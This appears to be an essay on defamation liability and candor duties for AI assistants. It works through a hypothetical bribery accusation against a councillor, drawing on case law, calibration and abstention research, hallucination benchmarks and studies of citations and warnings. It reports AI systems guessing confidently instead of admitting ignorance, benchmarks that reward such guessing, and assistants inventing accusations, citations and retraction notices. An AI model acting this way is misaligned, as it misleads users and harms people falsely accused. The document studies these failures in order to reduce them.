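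The case is a limited guide to modern assistants. Barry Sookman's blog post *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) notes that the chatbot reportedly didn't use AI. Air Canada didn't appear to rely on a website disclaimer, and it gave the tribunal no information about how it had built or tested the chatbot. Rivers therefore had little reason to explain what reasonable care would have involved.

People still propose making a machine a separate legal person. Claims Journal reports that Delaware officials unveiled a plan in July 2026 to give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. The plan would help Reyes only if such a firm had money or insurance to pay damages.

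*Moffatt* protects people who rely on a company's statements, so it offers Reyes little protection. Suppose a supplier pays for an AI assistant, reads in its answer that the builder bribed Reyes, and cancels a profitable contract. If the accusation is false, the supplier might have a claim against the AI company. But Reyes wasn't a customer and didn't rely on the answer. Air Canada could also have checked its own refund policy in minutes, whereas the AI company has no way to check whether the bribe happened.

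### General warnings and specific ones

Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) describes a brief in which Walters responded to OpenAI's disclaimers by comparing the company to a neighbourhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" The republication rule supports the comparison. A newspaper couldn't freely print false accusations just by adding a notice to every front page that some of its stories might be wrong.

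The Georgia and Munich courts gave different weight to what readers know about AI, partly because the readers in the two cases differed. Cason considered one experienced journalist, Riehl, who had received several warnings in the same conversation, while the Munich judges considered ordinary people reading a search page. A court hearing Reyes's case would have to decide whether the typical voter was more like Riehl or the people searching for a publisher.

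It should also distinguish a general warning from a specific one. "This assistant can make mistakes" applies equally to Reyes's committee memberships, which are easy to confirm, and to the alleged bribe, so the voter can't use it to decide which claim to doubt. A warning that the accusation comes from one anonymous post, and that a search found no support for it, gives the voter a reason to doubt that claim in particular. The specific warning satisfies much of the candor duty, while the general one mostly leaves the voter to do the checking.

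American law may nevertheless favor the general warning. In *Walters*, such a warning helped to show that OpenAI wasn't reckless. Reyes could cite a specific warning as evidence that the company had serious doubts about the claim, a risk that BuzzFeed also faced over the Steele dossier. That argument might fail because a model wrote the warning, and actual malice depends on what people at the company thought. But a rule that made the more candid answer legally riskier would discourage AI companies from letting their models give it.

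### Invented accusations and repeated ones

*Walters* and *Starbuck* concern accusations that an AI system allegedly invented, and *Moffatt* concerns a company's mistake about its own policy. The Munich case mainly concerns a mix-up, although it touches on anonymous reviews. None of these cases directly concerns an assistant that accurately reports a real accusation and names its source, as the more careful answers about Reyes would.

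When an assistant invents an accusation, the company is the obvious speaker, since no one else made the claim. When an assistant repeats the forum post, the poster is at least partly responsible. In the United States, an assistant that quotes the post and links to it looks much like the search engine in *O'Kroley*, so Section 230 might protect the company completely. If Section 230 didn't apply, the republication rule would put the company in the same position as a newspaper. American courts have yet to settle whether it applies, so the same accurate sentence could be entirely safe or legally risky.

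A sensible approach would be to hold the company responsible for whatever its system adds to a claim or removes from it, such as presenting five copies of one post as five sources or dropping the words "someone online says" from a stored note. The poster would be responsible for the original accusation. This would follow the material contribution test fairly closely and give companies a reason to preserve the source and any doubts about the claim.

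Reyes would still have no remedy against the company if the assistant accurately repeated a false accusation to thousands of voters. Section 230 already denies Reyes a remedy against the forum. But an assistant may bring the accusation to people who would never have visited the forum, so there is a reasonable case for at least requiring the company to act on complaints, as a bookshop must.

A court could apply this approach only if it knew the original claim. If the assistant found the post through a search, the company could produce the page and compare it with the answer. If the accusation came from training text, the company might be unable to show that anyone else had ever made it. The court could then fairly treat the accusation as the company's own, because Reyes would be even less able to trace it.

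## Whether an assistant can tell that a claim is unverified

If a company is responsible for what its assistant adds to a claim, it has good reason to make the assistant label doubtful accusations. But an assistant can label only the claims it recognizes as doubtful, so one that can't tell knowledge from guesswork will often break the duty of candor by accident.

### Calibration and abstention

Calibration is the match between a speaker's stated confidence and how often the speaker is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare it to weather forecasting. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. To measure a model's calibration, researchers ask it many questions with known answers, group its replies by confidence and check what share of each group is correct. If only 60% of the replies given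 with 90% confidence are right, the model is overconfident.

Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Similarly, a model could accurately estimate how often anonymous accusations against councillors are true and still have no evidence about the one against Reyes.

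Abstention means declining to answer because one doesn't know. Researchers measure it by letting a model say "I don't know" and counting its right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. They need all three counts because a model that abstains on every question gives no wrong answers.

Later training can make a model less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, reprint the company's charts for GPT-4, an old model. The charts show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its first training on text, but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the answers its makers prefer.

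### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn Einstein's birthday because it appears in many places, but if a birthday appears only once, the model has little basis for telling it from the 364 wrong dates. Their mathematics implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model will get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after its initial training. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

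Claims about an obscure councillor pose much the same problem as an obscure person's birthday. The result also assumes that all the training text is true, so a real model, trained on many false posts, may do worse.

A model could avoid these errors by learning to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. On those nine, a model that doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing, so a company that wants to top the leaderboards has a reason to train its model to guess.

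Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and tell the model the penalty in advance. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence the model should have before it answers. If its chance of being right is *p*, its average score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*). Multiplying this by (1 − *t*) gives *p* − *t*, so answering scores higher on average than abstaining only when *p* is greater than *t*.

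With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2). An answer the model is 60% confident in averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. With no penalty, the same guess averages 0.6.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | *t* = 0.75 (penalty 3) | *t* = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −2.8 | −8.5 |
| 60% | 0.6 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
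| 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The penalty corresponds to the ratio of harm to benefit when an assistant decides whether to mention an accusation. Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties should ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm varies with the question and the user. They would accept even an arbitrary threshold if everyone can see it.

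Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong marking still rewards guessing when the search is inconclusive. The assistant's search for evidence about Reyes is inconclusive in this way.

The proposal doesn't fully cover unverifiable claims, because testers have to mark the answers, and nobody can mark a "yes" or "no" about whether Reyes took the money as right or wrong. Testers could include such questions and accept only "I don't know", but that would penalize the more useful reply that one anonymous poster has made the accusation and nothing confirms it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" don't cover every kind of answer, and that a speaker can also signal doubt by hedging or leaving out details.

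### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, tests models' factual recall in subjects such as law, health and business. Its page for the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines a "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 10 has a rate of 30/40, or 75%.

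The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November. The other three come from the firm's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
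| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

These large differences show that a leading model can decline most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong, so a company whose model guesses more than half the time can't easily say that nothing better is possible.

But the rate doesn't measure how often a model is wrong overall. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test, with 79% of its answers correct and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67. That implies about 12% of its answers were wrong, or more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. By contrast, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. A user asking about Reyes's committee memberships would probably still prefer Fable, while someone asking about an accusation might prefer a model that declines more readily.

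Reasoning effort also affects the results. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% on medium effort and 11% on high, so more reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more willing to admit ignorance. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort, which makes the comparison between the companies slightly uneven.

Models have improved quickly. At the test's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate at maximum effort had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The firm has since removed the easiest questions, so the later 59% doesn't show that OpenAI's models have become worse.

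The test measures recall on questions that have correct answers, so it doesn't cover how a model handles a rumour it has just found on a forum. "Guess" is also a loose word for what the test counts. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that wrong answers can come from common misconceptions as well as random guessing. A model that absorbed the accusation against Reyes from its training text might repeat it with high confidence, and a rule to abstain when unsure wouldn't help.

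### Weighing one source against another

An assistant that finds the post through a search must instead judge how far to trust it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios in which sources disagree about a fact, such as where something is. In one set of tests, one source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in only four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which account it favoured. Then they swapped the two records and asked again.

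Most of the larger models identified the source with the better record almost every time, but they differed widely in whether they used that information. GPT-6 Sol always favoured the source with the better record, so swapping the records shifted its choices by 100 percentage points. The shift was 33 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.4. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller Chinese model, identified the better record 99.5% of the time, yet the swap had no effect on its choices. A model may therefore correctly describe a source as unreliable when asked and still rely on it.

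The experiment also tested whether models detect when several reports share one origin. Qwen3.5-27B did well. Its choices shifted by 2 points when a report was repeated, by 6 when a second speaker passed on the same report, and by 59 when the second speaker had a separate record of the event. The equivalent change, from a shared record to separate ones, shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 75 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42. However, Sol barely responded to shared origins in another set of scenarios, so a model that passes one such test may fail another.

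These results look better than those of Schuster and colleagues, who found that repeating a weak source's claim could reverse a model's preference. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues' scenarios stated where each report came from. The five accounts that copied the post about Reyes don't mention that they copied it, so an assistant would first have to compare their wording and dates to detect the copying.

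When the researchers added a trusted record that settled the disagreement, the better models were nearly always right. The differences between these models mattered mainly while the evidence was unresolved, as it is for Reyes. Zhang and colleagues also warn that relying more on a particular clue isn't necessarily better, because most of these disputes had no correct answer.

Models can also give too much weight to the newest information. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) reports that models relied on recency more consistently than on explicit information about reliability. If an inquiry cleared Reyes in March and somebody reposted the accusation in June, such a model might treat the repost as an update.

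Better instructions can help. With Qwen3.5-27B, restating the facts about each source increased the effect of swapping the records from 1 point to 26. Organizing those facts by source and adding a general rule for weighing evidence increased it to 64. The same changes had almost no effect on a smaller Qwen model. A company could easily add such a rule to its assistant's instructions, but it would need to test the result on its own model.

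An evaluation should also test for gullibility. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) treats how a system should choose between conflicting sources as an open question. It recommends testing the same question with genuine updates, plausible false updates and inadequate evidence. Otherwise, a model that has become easier to persuade could appear to have better judgment.

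### Findings that journals have withdrawn

Scientific retractions offer an easier test than the Reyes case, because journals publish retraction notices that anyone can look up. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three downloadable models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. The models couldn't search the web, but the retractions were old enough to appear in their training text. The models wrongly described 82 to 88% of the articles as not retracted, often on the grounds that the text they were given didn't mention a retraction.

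The models wrongly called only about one in a thousand sound articles retracted, but when they did, they sometimes invented a detailed retraction notice. In a follow-up test, Thelwall asked whether articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, and Gemma 3 reported them in at least 97% of the articles from every journal it checked. A model can therefore miss a real retraction and still find fault with nearly every article when asked to look for errors. A user who asks, "Is there anything suspicious about Reyes?" should be cautious about the answer for the same reason.

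Older consumer chatbots had the same weakness. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted articles. For each article, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles, a summary of the retracted article, whether it had been retracted, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight articles. Three tools designed for researchers did not do so for any article. The marking was strict, since calling a retracted article "controversial" counted as wrong, but that seems fair when the journal has formally withdrawn it.

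*AI misuse of retracted literature* describes a test of 93 questions about stem cells, each taken from a retracted article. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted articles for 74 answers, Grok 3 for 53, and DeepSeek for only one. DeepSeek's low count may not mean that it detected the retractions, because ChatGPT was also the best of the three at finding the specific article behind a question. In another experiment, described in The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, researchers asked ChatGPT directly about claims from retracted articles, and it called them false only 1% of the time.

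Models do much better when the warning is part of the text they read. Thelwall's sample of sound articles accidentally included three retracted ones with "RETRACTED" at the start of their titles, and the models recognized them in eight of nine attempts. The blogger aarontay informally tested academic search tools for *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* and found that one tool, Undermind, often flagged a retraction if the title in its records included that word, but missed it otherwise. Newer assistants that search the web should catch more retractions if they look for them. The post about Reyes has no such label, and no journal or court will add one.

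### Can a model "knowingly" mislead?

Lawyers' ethics rules mostly forbid *knowingly* false statements. That word can apply to a language model, because research cited by Kalai and colleagues shows that a model's replies about its own confidence, and the activity inside its network, help to predict whether an answer is right. An investigator could therefore ask an assistant, in a fresh conversation, how reliable an anonymous forum post is. If the assistant had told voters as a fact that Reyes took the money, but now replied "not at all", that would look a lot like knowing deception, or at least recklessness.

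Zhang and colleagues' experiment makes this inference doubtful. If a witness relied on a source they recognized as unreliable, a court could question them to find out whether they were dishonest or merely careless. With a model, the investigator has two inconsistent replies and no agreed way to decide which one represents its knowledge.

The company could avoid the problem by arguing that only people know things and that none of its employees had heard of Reyes, but the second claim would stop being true once Reyes complained. A knowledge test would also reward ignorance, as *St. Amant* does, because it would give the company a reason not to improve its model's ability to recognize weak sources.

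Rule 11's "reasonable inquiry" standard applies to conduct instead. The company's logs can show whether the assistant searched, which pages it opened and what it told the user. A judge can assess that record without deciding whether a model has beliefs. Courts already adjust the standard to the time and information a lawyer had, and they could do the same for an assistant that has to answer within a minute.

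A company can make the subject of a claim trigger a check, regardless of the model's confidence. For example, its assistant could search before repeating any accusation of crime against a living person. This addresses the objection that a duty of inquiry depends on calibration because an assistant has to doubt a claim before it will check it. Recognizing that a sentence accuses someone of bribery is much easier than judging whether the accusation is true.

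A more serious objection is that an assistant can search and then ignore the result. It might run 30 searches, find nothing to support an accusation and still state it as fact. The duty would have to cover the answer as well as the search, so that an auditor could compare what the assistant found with what it told the user. Even so, it is better to base a duty on whether the assistant inquired than on what it knew, because an auditor can find evidence of a breach in the logs and the company can fix the fault.

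### When to stop looking into Reyes

Suppose a voter asks whether Reyes took a bribe. The assistant should first find the original post and check whether the other posts are copies of it. Then it should search the council's minutes and other public records for anything that supports the claim or favours Reyes, such as a denial or a closed inquiry. It should also check the dates and make sure the records concern the same Dana Reyes.

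A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence against the bribe, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose, for illustration, that the accusation has a 20% chance of being true, that a real bribe would leave a trace in these records 10% of the time, and that the records never suggest a bribe that didn't happen. After an empty search, the chance that the accusation is true is (0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8), or about 18%. A second, equally weak and independent search that also found nothing would lower it only to about 17%.

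Now suppose the poster had claimed that Reyes voted for the builder's application, again with a 20% chance of being true, and that the minutes record such votes 99% of the time. If the minutes show no such vote, the chance falls to about 0.25%, so one search nearly settles the claim. Nobody knows the real figures for the bribe, so the assistant shouldn't give the user percentages like these.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a system should consider the resources its available checks require, how much they cover and how they could change what it does. By that standard, the assistant should stop checking when no remaining check it can make is likely to change its answer. Only the builder's accounts or a witness might settle the matter, and the assistant can't demand either. It shouldn't email the builder's staff to ask, because that would spread the accusation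 to people who may not have heard it.

If the voter asks only what is known about Reyes, the assistant can stop searching much sooner. Once it finds that the accusation comes from a single anonymous post, it has enough reason to leave it out. For a reporter who wants help with a story, the assistant should search longer and list the records that only a person could request.

The company could store the result with its date instead of repeating the whole search for the next voter who asks. It could search again when the council publishes new minutes, a newspaper mentions Reyes or Reyes writes in.

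## Whether sources and warnings protect the reader

When assistants present what they have found, about Reyes or anyone else, they commonly link to their sources and display a notice that they can make mistakes. A link helps only if the page supports the claim and the reader takes some notice of it, and a warning helps only if it changes what the reader believes. Researchers have tested most of these conditions, though usually with news stories and health questions rather than accusations against councillors.

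### Citations that don't support the claim

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025 (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries asked each assistant the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, and told it to use their own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own slant. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, at 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy.

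| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Some answers linked to real pages that didn't contain the claim, and others to pages that didn't exist. The Finnish broadcaster Yle complained of "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support it. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. It also often credited a broadcaster without linking to it. For example, it listed the causes of the Los Angeles fires "according to CBC News" above five links, none of them to CBC. The EBU suspects that the instruction to use a broadcaster's material caused this, so it might happen less often when users ask ordinary questions.

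Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't. An assistant that made the same mistake after finding nothing in the council's records would tell voters that the council had cleared Reyes.

In February 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran a narrower test, which it published as CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search, but the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%.

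The tools rarely expressed doubt. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but signalled a lack of confidence only 15 times, and it never declined to answer. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. Several tools cited a republished copy instead of the original, which could make a copy of the Reyes post look like a second source. The test was limited because the researchers ran each query only once and few people ask a chatbot to identify an excerpt.

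Companies have since replaced the models used in both tests, and 2025 already brought signs of progress. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, even though the first round had used paid versions of some assistants. Sourcing problems fell to between 10% and 15% for every assistant except Gemini, which stayed at about 47%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still relied on the 2025 figures in July 2026. Those figures are good evidence of how citations go wrong, but they don't reliably show how often it happens now.

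Even a perfect score for citation accuracy wouldn't protect Reyes, because an assistant could write "Reyes took money from a builder", link to the forum post, and pass a test that checks only whether the source contains the claim. The EBU's journalists also assessed source quality, and criticized ChatGPT for explaining East German voting with a Reddit thread. Yle's staff found that the assistants often presented social media posts and personal blogs alongside established news organizations without indicating that some were less credible.

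A poor citation can be worse than none. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that users tend to trust answers with references even when the references are irrelevant or invented. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes mixed experimental results, in which access to sources may help people spot wrong answers but citations can also raise trust when the support is weak.

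### How many readers open the links

Many people now see AI answers without asking for them. In *AI is becoming an information gateway*, Simon (2026) reports that 57% of people surveyed in nine countries had seen or used AI-generated search answers in the past week. Of those who used AI to answer factual questions, 75% trusted the answers, although only 21% of users said they chose AI because its information was more reliable. Most wanted a faster and easier answer, and checking sources removes much of that convenience.

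The best measurements of how often readers click on sources come from browsing records. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked 900 American adults through March 2025. They clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

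This wasn't an experiment, and Google shows summaries more often for long searches and questions, so the summary may not explain the whole difference. The researchers also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, and recorded at most three of each summary's sources, so they could have missed some clicks. People who look up a shop's opening hours also have little reason to check the source. Still, 1% would have to be a very large underestimate before a sourcing duty could depend on readers clicking the sources.

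People report clicking much more than this. In a British survey by Ipsos for the publishers' association AOP, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer, and 34% said the same of a Google search with an AI summary (Reeves, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, 2026). Press Gazette reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) warns that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that makes them look good.

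But the surveys and the browsing records also cover different people. People who choose a chatbot for news are often unusually interested in it, while Pew counted everyone who saw a summary. The Reuters Institute found that chatbot users were more likely than search or social media users to click because they wanted to verify something or learn about its source. In the institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, many people said they checked AI search answers, especially on health or politics. A bribery accusation against a councillor is political, so voters might check it more often than Pew's average suggests.

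The best case for links doesn't require most readers to click. If a thousand voters ask about the accusation against Reyes and 1% open the linked post, ten people see how little evidence it contains, and one of them might be a reporter. Reyes can also use the link to find out where the accusation came from, and an auditor can compare the page with the answer. A company should therefore provide links even if hardly anyone follows them.

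The other 990 voters see only the text of the answer. They will never learn that the source is one anonymous post if that appears only behind a link. AP's reporters must describe an anonymous source in the story itself, and an assistant has even more reason to do so.

### Testing warnings on readers

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, November 2026) compared a generic disclaimer with longer explanations of what can go wrong, in an experiment with 500 people divided into five groups. One group saw only the disclaimer. The other four read a series of cards about the risks of language models, either in general or in health matters, and with or without an explanation of how the models work. Everyone then saw the same five simulated conversations, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness.

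The cards reduced trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations compared with the disclaimer, a small to moderate effect, and the health-specific cards reduced it further. But they didn't make people more confident overall about deciding when to rely on AI. Confidence rose among people who knew more about AI and fell among those who dislike analytical thinking.

This suggests that a warning about the subject at hand has more effect than a generic one. But Zhou and colleagues measured trust and confidence rather than correct answers, so the result doesn't show that the warned readers judged any better. A voter who trusts everything less might doubt Reyes's committee memberships as much as the bribe. The participants also had to spend at least five seconds on each card, which is longer than most people will spend on a caveat. Every group saw at least a disclaimer, so the experiment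 can't show how much a disclaimer helps compared with no warning.

More detailed warnings don't always make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with an AI model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some saw no sign of the model's uncertainty. Others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of its reasoning, or red shading on the words it was least sure of. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding.

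The shading made people agree with the AI more. Scores for the whole answer or for each step didn't increase agreement, and they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also checked less themselves, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, though the questions may have been too hard.

These results suggest that a caveat attached to one claim may not work better than a general notice. But the displays used numbers and colours based on the model's own confidence, which is often too high. A caveat about Reyes would give evidence that readers can understand, such as who made the accusation and where the assistant looked. If the caveat led voters to skip their own search, they would lose little as long as the assistant had really searched, since the same public records would tell them nothing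 more.

The wording of a warning also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but…" made people rely less on a model when it was wrong, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but…" worked less well. General warnings can also help. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about the limits of language models reduced excessive trust.

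### Remembering the accusation and forgetting the source

Suppose a voter reads an answer in April that repeats an accusation against Reyes with a caveat, then votes in May. The caveat helps on election day only if the voter still connects it with the accusation. Psychologists studied this problem long before chatbots existed.

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss gave students articles that they attributed to trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. At first the trustworthy sources changed far more minds. Four weeks later the difference had nearly disappeared, partly because students had come to agree more with articles they had originally discounted. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. Kelman and Hovland found in 1953 that reminding people of the source brought the difference back, so the students had kept at least some memory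 of the source but had stopped connecting it with the claim.

The effect doesn't always occur. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined the results of many experiments and found that the effect was stronger when people learned of a reason for doubt after reading the message. That is a reason to put the source first. "An anonymous poster says that Reyes took money" should protect readers better than "Reyes took money, according to an anonymous poster", and both should protect them better than a notice at the bottom of the screen.

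Repeating a warning may not solve the problem. In *How Warnings About False Claims Become Recommendations* (2005), Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues told people, once or several times, that certain consumer claims were false. Repetition initially helped older adults remember that the claims were false, but three days later it made them more likely to remember the claims as true, because the claims felt familiar and their memory of the warnings had faded. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer explain in *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (2020) that later researchers have had trouble reproducing this kind of backfire, so it is a weak reason for leaving warnings out.

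In the experiment closest to the Reyes case, Wegner, Wenzlaff and colleagues (1981, *Incrimination Through Innuendo*) showed people headlines about political candidates. A question such as "Is Bob Talbert Linked With Mafia?" damaged a candidate's image even though it asserted nothing. Headlines denying such a link also did some damage, though much less. A direct accusation did less damage when it was attributed to a less credible newspaper, but questions did harm whatever their source.

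A caveat is longer and more informative than a headline, so it may protect readers better. But the experiment gives Reyes good reason to fear even a very careful answer, and it supports leaving out the accusation when a voter asks only what is known about Reyes.

An assistant can lose the caveat too, as Kwon found with stored notes that dropped the words marking a claim as hearsay. A voter who returns a month later might then get the accusation without the caveat, when their own memory of its source has also faded. The company can prevent the assistant's lapse by storing the source with the claim. It can also name the source again each time the accusation comes up, as Kelman and Hovland did.

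### Too many caveats

The main objection to caveats is that readers stop noticing them, and research on computer security supports this. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. The brain's response dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, but dropped less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

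Readers may stop noticing warnings they see often, but this is a stronger objection to a general notice than to a specific caveat. "AI can make mistakes" appears under every answer, so a regular user has seen it hundreds of times. A caveat that a claim comes from one forum post and that a search of the council's minutes found nothing is new to the reader. Readers would be more likely to ignore specific caveats too if the assistant hedged every sentence, including those giving the dates of council meetings.

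Using caveats sparingly creates a different danger, because readers may assume that anything without a caveat is reliable. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. The effect went away when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, because readers could then tell that an unlabeled headline was merely unchecked.

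An assistant could do something similar by saying what it has confirmed. If it tells the voter that the council's website lists Reyes on the planning committee, but that only an anonymous post supports the bribery allegation, the voter can compare the evidence for each claim. This takes a few more words, but it lets the assistant save its caveats for claims that need them, starting with accusations against living people.

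### Two answers to the same voter

Suppose a voter asks whether Reyes took money from a builder. An assistant that relies on a link and a general warning might answer:

> Dana Reyes, a town councillor, has been accused of taking money from a builder. [Link to the forum]
>
> AI can make mistakes. Check important information.

Everything in this answer is accurate, but a voter could easily take "faces an accusation" to mean a police charge, and would have to open the link to learn that it doesn't.

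An assistant that attaches the warning to the claim might answer:

> I don't know. One anonymous poster on a local forum says that Reyes took money from a builder, but gives no evidence. [Link to the post] I searched the council's minutes, the register of interests, court records and local newspapers today, and found nothing that confirms or refutes the accusation. A cash payment might not appear in any of them, so my search doesn't show that it is false.

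The evidence favours the second answer. The strongest reason is that a voter who never opens the link still learns that the source is one anonymous post. The evidence on immediate belief is reasonably good, since first-person doubt and warnings about a particular subject have both made people rely on AI less or trust it less. Research on memory also supports naming the source before the accusation, as the second answer does, though most of it is decades old and none of it involved chatbots.

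There is much less evidence that the second answer would lead voters to better judgments. None of these experiments compared a general notice with a written caveat about a single accusation, and nobody can tell whether a voter's belief about the bribe is right. The nearest substitute would be to test both kinds of answer on a mix of old accusations that investigators later settled, asking readers what they believe immediately and a month later.

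The delay affects whether to mention an accusation at all. In the earlier example, a caveat that halved the harm of a false accusation lowered the threshold for mentioning it from 80% to about 67%. If the caveat fades until it removes only a tenth of the harm, the threshold rises back to about 78%. A company that measured the effect of its caveats only on the day people read them would therefore overestimate how often it should repeat an accusation.

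## Whether an AI system can take a claim back

If a reader forgets a caveat, a later correction might still undo the harm. A newspaper can correct itself fairly well. It prints the correction where its regular readers may see it and amends the online story, so roughly the same people see the mistake and the correction. The newspaper also knows exactly which words it is withdrawing.

Each voter who asks an assistant about Dana Reyes gets a differently worded answer in a private chat and may never open that chat again. A British minister who misleads the Commons has a single official record to correct, whereas an AI company has to stop its assistant from repeating the accusation and also reach the people who have already read it.

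### Stopping the next answer

The crudest fix is to block the person's name. In late 2024 users noticed ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, but ChatGPT also stopped at the names of Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom it had falsely accused of sexual harassment. Blocking Reyes's name would hide the accusation, but also how Reyes voted, and it would affect everyone else called Dana Reyes. It also would not stop an answer that accused "the newest member of the planning committee" without using the name.

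If the assistant found the accusation through a search, Reyes could ask the forum to delete the post. But copies may survive on other sites, and deleting a post can't fix an error that no source contains. In the Munich case, for example, the publishers could only turn to Google. PPC Land reports that a search on 10 February still produced a similar answer after the publishers had sent Google a formal warning.

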